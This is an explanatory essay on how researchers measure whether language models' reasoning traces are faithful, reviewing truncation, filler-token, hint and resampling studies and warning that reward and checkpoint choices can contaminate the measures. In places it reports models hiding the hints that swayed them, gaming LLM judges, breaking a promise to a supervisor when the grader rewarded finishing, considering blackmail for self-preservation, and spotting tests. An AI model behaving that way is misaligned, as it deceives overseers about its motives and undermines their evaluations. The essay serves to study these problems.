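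The three tests in the table come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), who used an Anthropic assistant with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question they collected 100 reasoning traces, most three to six sentences long. They cut each trace short after each sentence in turn and recorded how often the model's answer differed from the one it gave after the full trace. In a separate test, they had another model add a mistake to one sentence and let the assistant continue from there. The last two columns below show how often the answer changed, on a scale where 0 means never.

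| Questions | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Effect of cutting | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the easy science questions, the assistant almost always gave the same answer even when its trace was changed. On algebra, the trace often determined the answer. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies on its trace more when it can't do the task without one. On LogiQA, the trace changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point.

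In another test, accuracy stayed about the same when a model reworded the traces. This makes it unlikely that the assistant's choice of words carried hidden useful information. The assistant was trained on human preferences, not outcome rewards, and its traces were very short by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about today's reasoning models.

### What a row of dots can do

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer trace gives it more computation whatever the trace says. Lanham and colleagues replaced traces with dots to test whether the extra computation alone improves accuracy, and found no gain.

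Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, found tasks where the dots do help. They trained models with 34 million parameters on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model receives a list of digit strings and must determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three strings qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0. With dots between the list and the answer, the models reached 100% accuracy. Without the dots, they failed on longer lists even after five times as many training steps.

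Each dot gives the network another place to do part of the work, such as adding one pair of strings. The parts have to be independent, because a dot can't record a result for the next dot to build on. Training models to use the dots was also difficult. They learned to do so only when their training included written solutions that split the problem into independent parts, and solutions in which each step depended on the last didn't work.

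Large models can now benefit from filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested two open-weight models on questions that required finding two facts and adding them. Adding 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and adding 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. On a puzzle about letter positions, DeepSeek V3 improved from 61% to 70%. Filler placed before the question had no effect, which fits the idea that the model uses the extra tokens to work on the question.

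These gains are modest, but they mean that if a model does better with a trace than without one, that doesn't prove the words in the trace matter. Comparing the trace with filler of the same length is a fairer test.

### Calculating causal importance and sufficiency

Cutting a trace in one place gives only one comparison. Yu and colleagues define *causal importance* (CIR) by cutting the trace after every token. Let p_k be the probability of the model's answer when it has only the first k tokens of the trace, and p_T the probability when it has all T tokens. Then

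CIR = (1/T) × [JS(p_1, p_T) + JS(p_2, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)]

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are:

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With base-2 logarithms, JS is 0 when the probabilities are equal and 1 when one of them is 0 and the other is 1.

Suppose two models write the same trace for Maya's problem. For brevity, this example divides the trace into four pieces instead of single tokens. The probabilities are invented.

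| Trace so far ends with | Model A's probability of 19 | Model B's probability of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| "Maya buys" | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| "4 packs of 6 pens" | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| "which makes 24" | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| "and 24 − 5 = 19" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **CIR** | **0.36** | **0.002** |

For model A, the four divergences are 0.62, 0.62, 0.21 and 0, which average 0.36. Model B assigned 19 a probability near 1 from the start, so its trace has almost no causal importance, even though the text is identical to model A's.

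*Sufficiency* (SR) depends on the text instead. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to another model, the verifier, with instructions to follow the trace and add no knowledge of its own. The verifier answers once with the question and once without it:

SR = 1 if the verifier's two answers are the same, and 0 otherwise

A verifier given "4 × 6 = 24, and 24 − 5 =" gets 19 with or without the question, so the SR is 1. Given "Packs of pens, so this needs care", it may work out 19 from the question despite its instructions, but it cannot do so without the question, so the SR is 0. As written, the formula also gives 1 if the verifier finds no answer either time. Anyone who reuses the formula should count that case as 0.

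### What training on answers did to 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues used ReasoningGym, a collection of tasks that a program can generate and score, such as rotating a grid of numbers, sorting words and solving small sudokus. They chose 40 tasks that Qwen2.5-3B could do only some of the time. They started from the instruction-tuned model, which had no earlier RLVR, and trained it with GRPO on 20,000 examples of each task, allowing up to 1,024 tokens for the trace.

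CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Tasks with a low CIR or SR before training rarely improved much on that measure. On a task that applies a series of operations to a grid, accuracy improved, but the traces shrank to a general plan with no intermediate grids. In a similar run with a Llama model, the trace for one number puzzle ended up as "reasoning process here", placeholder text from the prompt.

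Taken separately, though, each measure held steady or rose on more than half the tasks. Both rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, but SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller improvements. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 also did better than the smaller one, and its SR generally rose during training.

Results were clearly favourable on the hardest problems in the MATH collection, where CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42, and accuracy from 11% to 56%. Yu and colleagues suggest that learning to solve these problems requires better intermediate reasoning. So the study shows that outcome rewards don't always improve traces, but it doesn't show that they usually make traces worse.

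### Training the same model without a trace

If a task doesn't require a reasoning trace, a model that never writes one should learn the task just as well. To test this, Yu and colleagues trained separate copies of the model with the same settings but a prompt that made them answer immediately.

On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the copies that wrote traces finished 5.3 points less accurate on average than those that answered directly. On tasks where at least one measure had ended high, the copies that wrote traces were 18 points more accurate.

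This is the study's most useful control because a low CIR alone might only mean that cutting the trace is a poor test. This experiment involves no cutting and supports the same conclusion. The comparison was also fair to the copies that answered directly because, unlike the loan-officer model described earlier, they had been trained to answer without a trace.

The control shows whether the task requires a trace, but not whether a particular model relies on one. A copy trained without a trace may learn a different method and be just as accurate as a copy trained with one, so the copy trained with a trace could still rely on it. This model's low CIR is evidence that it didn't, which makes the two results stronger together than separately.

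### A few worked examples before training

Yu and colleagues then took eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended close to zero. They had a stronger model, o3-mini, write solutions as if teaching a student, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on some of these before starting RLVR. The fine-tuning covered only the traces, without the final answers. The approximate values at the end of RLVR were:

| Expert traces | CIR | SR |
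|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without expert traces but reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of traces. After 64 examples, the model's solutions to the grid task listed the grid after each operation.

This changes how we should read the low scores on those tasks. The model had settled on a weak method that didn't use the trace, even though a better method that did use it was available. It still failed about 70% of the time, so its traces hadn't fallen out of use because it could already do the tasks perfectly without them. RLVR apparently couldn't reinforce the better method because the model hardly ever wrote the traces that method needed.

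The gain in accuracy may partly come from the teacher's worked solutions, which show how to do a task as well as how to write about it. But two examples can't teach much about a task, and just two raised SR from almost zero to nearly a half.

### Measuring one step at a time

CIR gives one number for a whole trace. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) scored individual steps in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, the study of open reasoning models that Quanta Magazine cited.

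One test changes the numbers in a step slightly, makes the model answer straight after it, and measures how much the probability of the model's original answer changes. This is done twice, first with the earlier steps intact and then with their numbers changed too. The step's score is the average size of the two changes in probability. Suppose changing "24 − 5 = 19" lowers the probability of 19 from 0.95 to 0.35 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.80 to 0.30 when they are changed. The differences are 0.60 and 0.50, so the step scores 0.55.

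The second measurement is meant to detect steps that duplicate earlier ones. If a trace has already established that 4 × 6 = 24, altering a later line that repeats it may not change the answer. But if the earlier line is wrong, the model may need the correct repetition to get the right answer.

Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less, meaning it changes the probability by at most half a percentage point. On the MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, about 35% of those from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% of those from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps. Many of these steps were calculations, and some were passages where the model appeared to check its work.

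The method probably understates the importance of early steps. In a long solution, an error in the second line might ruin everything that follows. But if the model has to answer right after that line, it will probably fail with or without the error, so that line will score close to zero. Later steps did score higher on average. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss some causal pathways.

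On the other hand, they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces, and the model kept most of its accuracy when it answered from the rest. Its accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps instead. So many low-scoring steps were dispensable, at least for a model that could still read the others.

### Reading a low score

The obvious explanation for a low score is that the written reasoning doesn't affect the answer. A phrase like "This needs care" would then contribute nothing, but it could still survive training, as the argument about vestigial reasoning predicts.

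The model may also have worked out the answer internally before writing anything. Someone who already knows that 4 × 6 − 5 is 19 can still explain it afterwards, and interrupting the explanation wouldn't change the answer. Models can solve a growing range of problems this way. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems without written working when those problems would take a strong mathematics competitor about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining, so low scores on easy problems will probably become more common.

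A low score therefore isn't evidence that a model can't reason. The hidden computation might be a general method or a shortcut, and interfering with the trace can't show which, because neither depends on it.

The answer can also stay the same because the trace contains redundant steps. A trace might include both "4 × 6 = 24" and "6 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 24". Altering either line alone could leave the answer at 19, while altering both changes it. Testing one line at a time would then make each look useless, although the model was using them. A model may also notice the planted mistake and correct it, so the answer can stay the same even when the model has read the altered step.

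*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures a step by how much it changes the model's chance of success when the model continues from there. It attributes low values either to an answer that was already settled or to a step that adds nothing useful. Among responses that ended in wrong answers, it found that ordinary models were locked into the wrong answer from the start in only 1% to 3% of cases, and a reasoning model in 12.4%. In most failures, then, something in the text still affected the outcome.

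These explanations predict different results, so researchers can test them. If the model settled on the answer in advance, it should give that answer with high confidence before writing any reasoning. If several steps repeat the same information, altering all of them together should change the answer. If the model is correcting planted mistakes, the text it writes next will usually contain the correction.

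### The trouble with cutting and editing

A reasoning model learns to answer after finishing its trace, so stopping it halfway through a calculation and asking for an answer puts it in a situation its training didn't cover. Its confidence in 19 may fall because it lacks the remaining steps or because the interruption is unfamiliar. Both effects raise CIR, but only the first shows that the model needed its reasoning.

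Edited steps have the same problem. A model rarely writes errors like "4 × 6 = 26", so how it responds to an inserted one may not show how it responds to its own mistakes.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, 2025) recommends resampling instead of inserting text by hand. Researchers return to the point just before a sentence and let the model continue many times. Some continuations will contain the idea in that sentence and others won't, so comparing their answers shows how much the idea matters. Every continuation is text the model might have written. In decision-making tasks, inserting text by hand had small and unstable effects compared with resampling.

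Resampling also deals with ideas that come back. If the model makes the same point again two sentences after researchers remove it, the removal tested very little. Macar therefore counts how many rounds of resampling it takes to get rid of an idea, and measures the idea's effect only when it is completely absent. In one set of scenarios, a model considered blackmail and wrote about preserving itself. Those sentences had little causal effect on the decision, although a reader would naturally take self-preservation to be the motive.

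This method takes a lot of compute because each sentence needs many continuations. A precaution that takes less is to cut or edit traces the model shouldn't need, such as those for sums it reliably does without working. If its confidence falls on these problems too, the disruption alone accounts for some of the effect.

### Why a high score does not make the steps valid

A model can depend heavily on bad reasoning. If it needs the trace "4 × 6 = 25, and 25 − 5 = 19" to arrive at 19, removing the trace will lower its confidence in that answer, so CIR will be high. SR can also be high, because a verifier following those steps with the 19 deleted gets 20 whether or not it sees the question. Its two answers agree, so SR is 1 even though the model answered 19.

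An example from Yu and colleagues shows that a model can reach the correct answer through wrong reasoning. The model had to find the area of the region where y is at least |x| and at most 3 − |x|, which is a square with an area of 4.5. After training, it wrote a long trace that described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), gave it a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, and got ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5. The first two corners aren't in the region. Yu and colleagues use this trace to show that training made the reasoning clearer and more detailed, which it did, but the reasoning is wrong and still received full reward.

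The example comes from the MATH run in which both measures rose. Those increases are good evidence that the model came to depend more on its traces and that the traces contained more of what a reader needs. Someone would still have to grade the steps to learn whether they were valid.

### Planting a hint

Even a trace that the model depends on can leave out the real reason for its answer. In hint tests, researchers supply a reason themselves and check whether the trace omits it.

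*CRoS* (2026) uses questions that the model normally gets right and adds a hint pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint is the likely cause. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the suggested answer. The score is the share of these switches in which the trace acknowledges the hint's influence.

The best-known results come from Anthropic's 2025 experiments, which used six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in these experiments Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When a model learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning, it mentioned them in its traces less than 2% of the time, and an outcome reward gives it no incentive to mention them.

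Young gave the same kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They also varied by type of hint, and models acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that appealed to their tendency to agree with people. Model family and training method predicted acknowledgment rates better than size did, but families differ in too many ways for this to show which part of the training was responsible.

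The figures also depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. Young cites an earlier analysis in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart. For example, a trace may mention the professor only at the end, to note that the professor's answer matches its own, and graders can reasonably disagree about whether that counts as acknowledging influence.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating every unmentioned hint as a sign that the trace is unfaithful. A trace summarises a very large computation, so it always leaves things out. In their experiments with three small instruction-tuned models, at least 80% of traces failed the hint test. When they replaced those traces with three dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings and 60% of the time in one, so the model was using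 many of the traces that had failed the test.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled repeatedly and checked whether at least one trace mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model's rate rose to nearly 90% with 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that single traces are often just incomplete. But the measure works like pass@k. A model that mentions the hint in just 13% of its traces will do so at least once in 16 attempts about 89% of the time, yet someone reading one trace would usually find no mention of it. For hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, extra attempts made little difference.

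Their stronger point is that a hint can affect the answer through the trace. Suppose a professor suggests 18 for Maya's problem, and the model writes "4 × 6 = 24, and 24 − 5 = 18". The trace may well have caused the answer, and cutting it could change the result. Calling the trace incomplete still seems too generous, because it makes the professor's influence look like a subtraction error. A teacher who read it would correct the arithmetic and never learn about the professor.

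Hint tests can only detect influences that researchers plant. A model that acknowledges every hint may still not mention a shortcut it learned during training, and the tests would miss this because nobody put that shortcut in the prompt or knows to look for it.

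## Keeping the measure of reasoning separate from the reward

If training on right answers leaves a model with traces that barely affect its answers, an obvious remedy is to reward traces that do. This may well improve the reasoning, but it makes the test circular in a second way, because a rise in the rewarded measure no longer shows that the reasoning has improved.

Agreement between a model's attempts is a simple example. If most attempts at a problem end in the same answer, that answer is more likely to be right, so developers without an answer key sometimes reward agreement with the majority. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy under such rewards often rose at first and then fell sharply. The models ended up giving the same answer to every problem in a batch, so their almost perfect agreement was no evidence that the answers were right.

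Using the same measure to improve a system and to score it can exaggerate the improvement, even when the improvement is real. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, used a language-model judge to reorder the results of search systems, and human assessors confirmed that this made the results better. When the same judge then scored the reordered results, twelve systems got more than 0.95 out of 1, while human assessors gave them between 0.68 and 0.72.

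### Rewarding causal importance and sufficiency

Yu and colleagues tried this remedy with their own two measures, causal importance (CIR, how much the answer depends on the trace) and sufficiency (SR, whether another model can recover the answer from it). They trained with

reward = score for the answer + α × SR

or with β × CIR in place of α × SR. An OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, calculated SR for every attempt during training. To save computation, CIR used ten cutoff points instead of one per token.

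With α or β set to 1, the rewarded measure ended higher than under an answer-only reward, and final accuracy was about the same. Three more runs with a CIR weight of 0.8 also reached the usual accuracy, though they improved more slowly at first. The SR reward was tested in only one run because of the cost of calling gpt-4o-mini.

A model could raise its CIR without reasoning any better. Suppose it can work out silently that Maya has 19 pens left, but learns to write text that makes 19 look unlikely until the end. If the probability of 19 after each quarter of the trace is 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.95, CIR is 0.59, compared with 0.36 for the valid derivation in the previous section. Nothing in the paper suggests that the models learned to do this, but CIR couldn't reveal it if they had.

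The more persuasive result is that rewarding one measure generally raised the other. A trace that merely delays the answer shouldn't raise SR, because it gives gpt-4o-mini no reasoning to follow. However, both measures correlated with trace length in the smallest Qwen model (0.7 for CIR and 0.59 for SR), so a reward that simply made traces longer might raise both.

### How independent the stricter check is

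SR depends on whether gpt-4o-mini needs the question, so a model could score well by copying the question into its trace. To guard against this, Yu and colleagues built a stricter version, SR–, which also removes any paraphrase of the question before gpt-4o-mini reads the trace. The gains remained on SR–, so restating the question can't explain all of them.

SR– is a good check for one trick, restating the question, but it isn't independent evidence of better reasoning because it is the same test as SR with that one loophole closed. SR deletes the answer only where it appears exactly, so if the answer is 19, "one less than 20" would survive. Removing restatements of the question wouldn't necessarily catch that phrase either.

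Yu and colleagues made two further checks. First, they had gpt-4o-mini look for concrete steps, explicit calculations and varied wording in the traces. The new rewards made concrete steps and explicit calculations more common, but gpt-4o-mini had also supplied the SR reward. Second, they recalculated SR with gpt-4.1-mini, and the two models' estimates of the change in SR had a correlation of 0.97. That is reassuring, but both models come from OpenAI and may make the same mistakes. Graders that agree on ordinary traces can also disagree once a model has been trained to satisfy one of them.

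None of these checks tests whether the steps are right. In one published example, a model trained with the CIR reward had to count the ones in the binary form of 102,202,527. It wrote a string with 8 ones and counted 16. The correct number is 17. The trace has concrete steps and a calculation, but both the binary conversion and the count are wrong. So the experiment gives fair evidence that the traces became more specific and that the model relied on them more, but little evidence that they became more valid.

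### Ranking the right answers by their reasoning

*Prioritizing the Best*, the study of models that read images as well as text, used different questions for training and testing. It started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct and compared ordinary RLVR with three rewards that also depended on the reasoning. One came from a process reward model and another from a judge that scored each trace separately. For the third, the judge ranked all the attempts that answered the same problem correctly.

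The ranking reward gives an attempt one point for each attempt ranked below it and half a point for each tie. It then divides the total by the number of other attempts and subtracts the group's average. If four attempts have the right answer, and the judge puts one first, two in a tie and one last, their adjustments are +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Each of these attempts also gets the usual reward of 1 for a right answer, while wrong answers get 0. The judge therefore can't give a wrong answer a higher reward than a right one.

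The table gives averages over five sets of 500 problems. A mismatch means the trace points to an answer other than the model's final answer.

| Training | Right answers | Right, but with a mismatch | Right and matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 1.7% | 47.3% |
| RLVR | 53.6% | 6.2% | 47.4% |
| RLVR and process reward model | 49.1% | 2.3% | 46.8% |
| RLVR and separate scores | 53.8% | 1.5% | 52.3% |
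| RLVR and ranking | 55.9% | 1.2% | 54.7% |

In training, gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, was the judge for both the separate scores and the ranking. It couldn't see the images. The paper doesn't name the judge used for testing, so a reader can't tell whether the two judges were related.

The training judge assessed the quality of the argument, while the test judge only compared the trace's conclusion with the final answer. A model can't pass that comparison just by writing in a style that the training judge scores highly. But a trace containing "4 × 6 = 25, and 25 − 5 = 19" would pass if the final answer were 19, even though both steps are wrong. So 54.7% is not the share of problems solved with valid reasoning.

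The test judge, which read only text, also made mistakes. Manual inspection showed that it sometimes reported a false mismatch when the answer options appeared only in the image or when the model changed its answer late in the trace. The paper doesn't report how often the judge agreed with people.

Ranking beat ordinary RLVR by 7.3 points in the last column, of which 2.3 came from extra right answers and 5.0 from fewer mismatches. The 2.3 points are the safer part of the result because the accuracy figures don't depend on this judge. The 5.0 points are also plausible, but most of them come from avoiding mismatches that ordinary RLVR added, since the untrained model had a mismatch in only 1.7% of cases.

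### Rewarding each step in a small model

Rewarding steps doesn't necessarily make traces more valid. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K. Their step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for very long traces. In the table, accuracy is measured on all 1,319 test problems and the other two columns on 45 of them.

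| Reward | Right answers | Steps that match the reference | Valid traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 53.8% | 77% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 64% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answers | 61.1% | 84% | 60% |

In the paper's own results, traces from step-only training were less valid than those from answer-only training, although the abstract describes them as more valid. Before training, 56% of the model's traces were valid and 79% of its steps matched the reference. Training on steps alone therefore left the model with a lower score on what that training rewarded, at least on these 45 problems.

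The accuracy gain is more informative because the step-only reward had no separate term for the final answer, though the last reference step usually contains it. The gain is reasonable evidence that the model got better at solving the problems, but someone who saw only that gain could easily conclude that the steps had improved as well.

The validity results are too uncertain to settle the question. The rates of 22% and 40% correspond to 10 and 18 valid traces, and each reward had only one training run. Adding a small reward for answers also changed the result completely, which may be a real effect or noise.

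### When the model can recognise the test

A model may learn what a grader favours even if that grader never contributes to its reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether longer reinforcement learning makes a model act more on what it believes its grader favours. They used four checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3, all taken before any safety training.

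If they had stated the grader's preference in the prompt, the model might have disbelieved it or suspected a test. They instead fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers single quotation marks in code and users who prefer double ones. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The basic measure is

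gap = (use of single marks when the grader prefers them) − (use of single marks when the users prefer them)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Over 14 coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less, so the later checkpoints are unlikely to have merely absorbed the documents better.

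In another test, which involved honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed this.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
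|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The evidence comes from a single training run, and the trend was weaker and less consistent on two of the four main coding tasks. Released models may also behave differently. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, when a direct instruction conflicted with a hint about the reward, the late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the released version of o3 did.

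Højmark and colleagues studied coding style and honesty, not the validity of reasoning. But a model with this tendency that recognises a test of reasoning could write whatever it expects the grader to like, such as neat numbered steps, which would raise its score even though nobody had rewarded that score. The late checkpoint changed its behaviour after training on documents about a grader, so published papers on how to grade traces might also affect a model that trains on them. The effect would probably be much smaller, because the researchers used about 20 million tokens for each copy, whereas these would be a few papers in a huge training set.

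Models can also recognise when they are being tested for this tendency. In one example that Højmark and colleagues selected, GPT-5.5 was told that the grader's requirements conflicted with what users wanted. It took this to be a test and wrote the code the way users wanted. A good result is therefore more convincing when the problem looks like ordinary work and the prompt doesn't mention grading.

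### How choosing a checkpoint contaminates a measure

Researchers can create the second circle even if they keep the measure out of the reward. Suppose they save three checkpoints and publish the one whose traces a grading model scores highest. Suppose also that the grader accepts every valid trace and some flawed ones.

| Checkpoint | Traces that are really valid | Flawed traces that the grader accepts | Traces that the grader approves |
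|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 68% |
| B | 55% | 40% | 73% |
| C | 62% | 10% | 66% |

They choose B because the grader accepts its flawed traces most often, even though B has the fewest valid traces. Grading new traces from B wouldn't help, because the same grader would make the same mistakes.

Scoring the selected checkpoint again on fresh traces corrects for luck in the selection. If ten checkpoints are equally good and chance moves each score by about 3 points, the highest of the ten scores will be about 4.6 points too high on average. That advantage should disappear on the fresh traces.

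In *Prioritizing the Best*, the ordinary RLVR run's share of right and matching answers peaked at about 51.2% after 20 to 30 steps, then fell to 47.4% by step 140. Picking the checkpoint with the highest share would have cut the ranking method's lead from 7.3 points to about 3.5.

Using a measure to choose settings has the same effect. Yu and colleagues picked their reward weights partly by checking which ones raised CIR and SR. Palandye and colleagues measured accuracy on the GSM8K test problems after every pass through the training data, so choosing the best pass by those scores would inflate the accuracy. In the discussion under *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one participant worries that AI developers change their methods by hand until signs of misbehaviour go away, which the participant calls "hill climbing but one step removed".

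### What to hold back and what to record

Before training starts, researchers should set aside at least one measure of a different kind from anything they reward. If the reward comes from a model that reads the reasoning steps, they could hold back a test that alters a step and records whether the answer changes. On tasks with exact rules, they could hold back a program that checks each step. Another version of the rewarded score, like SR–, can still help catch a known trick, but it can't replace a different kind of measure.

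Any judge model used for the final test should come from a different model family than the training judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a check for use during training, in which the training judge and a stronger judge from another family grade the same responses every 20 steps. If the training judge's scores rise while the other judge's fall, the model is probably learning to exploit the training judge. A constant bias in either judge couldn't make their scores move in opposite directions.

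*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and regrades responses with three models from different companies, counting a criterion as met only if all three agree. The panel uses the same list of criteria as the training judge, so it can expose the judge's mistakes but not faults in the list. Dietz and colleagues warn that different model families may also share biases because their training data overlaps. All nine graders Sun and colleagues tested were too lenient when the answer was right, so swapping one for another wouldn't have removed that problem.

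For this reason, researchers should also have people grade a sample of traces, as described earlier. The researchers shouldn't look at the grades until they have fixed the reward, the settings and the checkpoint. If they look early and then change any of these, they have used the sample for selection and need a new one.

They should also publish a record of how they used each measure. For an invented study, it might look like this:

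| Measure | In the reward | Used to choose settings or checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on training problems | Yes | No |
| Step scores from grader A | Yes | Yes |
| Step scores from grader B, another family | No | Yes |
| Effect of altering a step | No | No |
| Human grades for 300 traces | No | No |

In this record, a rise in grader A's scores would be weak evidence that reasoning improved, and a rise in grader B's would be somewhat stronger evidence. The main evidence would come from the last two rows.

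## Testing on problems the reward did not cover

Researchers can hold back kinds of problem from the reward, as well as a measure of reasoning. A *transfer test* uses problems that differ from the rewarded ones in a chosen way. If the new problems lack the cue that a shortcut depends on, the shortcut should fail, while a general method should still work.

In the earlier invented example, a trained reasoner got 95% of familiar problems right and a shortcut user got 90%, so a right answer was almost no evidence of reasoning. Now suppose Maya's story begins with the 5 pens she already has. If the reasoner gets 85% of such problems right and the shortcut user only 5%, a right answer is 17 times as likely to come from the reasoner, and a wrong answer is about 6 times as likely to come from the shortcut user. This test works only for shortcuts that fail on the new problems, so researchers need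 to decide which shortcut they suspect before choosing the problems.

### Four ways to change a problem

| Change | Example | Shortcut it can expose | Shortcut that may survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instance | Maya buys 7 packs of 3 pens and gives 4 away | Recalling a stored answer | Multiplying the first two numbers and subtracting the third |
| Altered wording | Maya gave away 5 pens after buying 4 packs of 6 | Using the numbers in the order they appear | Picking operations from words such as "packs" and "gave away" |
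| Greater length or complexity | Maya buys pens and gives some away every day for a month | Completing a familiar two-step solution | Repeating "multiply, then subtract" for each day |
| New kind of task | Maya has 19 pens left, so how many packs did she buy? | Any method that fits only one kind of question | A separate shortcut for the new kind |

Small changes to a prompt can lower a score without exposing a shortcut. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts in families of four close variants. The best five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but succeeded consistently on only 85.8% of families. A model that fails 3% of prompts at random would get all four variants right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴), so random failures could account for most of the drop.

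Longer problems are easy to generate, but failures on them are hard to interpret, as the argument over Apple's puzzles shows.

### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles whose rules stay the same as the puzzles get larger, and used a program to check every move.

| Puzzle | Goal | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
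| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers along a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their agents across a river, never leaving an actor with another agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks to match a target | Depends on the arrangement |

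"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3. It collected 25 samples per model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. The non-reasoning models did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models were ahead on medium ones, and both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. The reasoning models wrote longer traces as the puzzles grew, then shorter ones near the point of collapse, although they had plenty of tokens left.

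Two other results suggest that the models weren't applying a general method. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help on the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Claude also solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed the three-pair River Crossing, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and that the models had therefore seen few of them.

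### Output limits, impossible puzzles and slips

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-seat boat, yet Apple had mistakenly scored the models as failing those puzzles. Apple's revised paper leaves them out. The failures at three pairs still count, because that puzzle has a solution.

Lawsen also blames the collapse on the length of the answers. At about 10 tokens per move, the 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 disks, so it can't explain a collapse at eight. Lawsen accepts this but argues that models cut their answers short before reaching the limit, and cites one that wrote that it was stopping to avoid making its answer too long. Shojaee and colleagues have a good reply, because a model that merely stopped early wouldn't make a wrong move, and with eight disks the first wrong move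 typically came around move 40 of 255.

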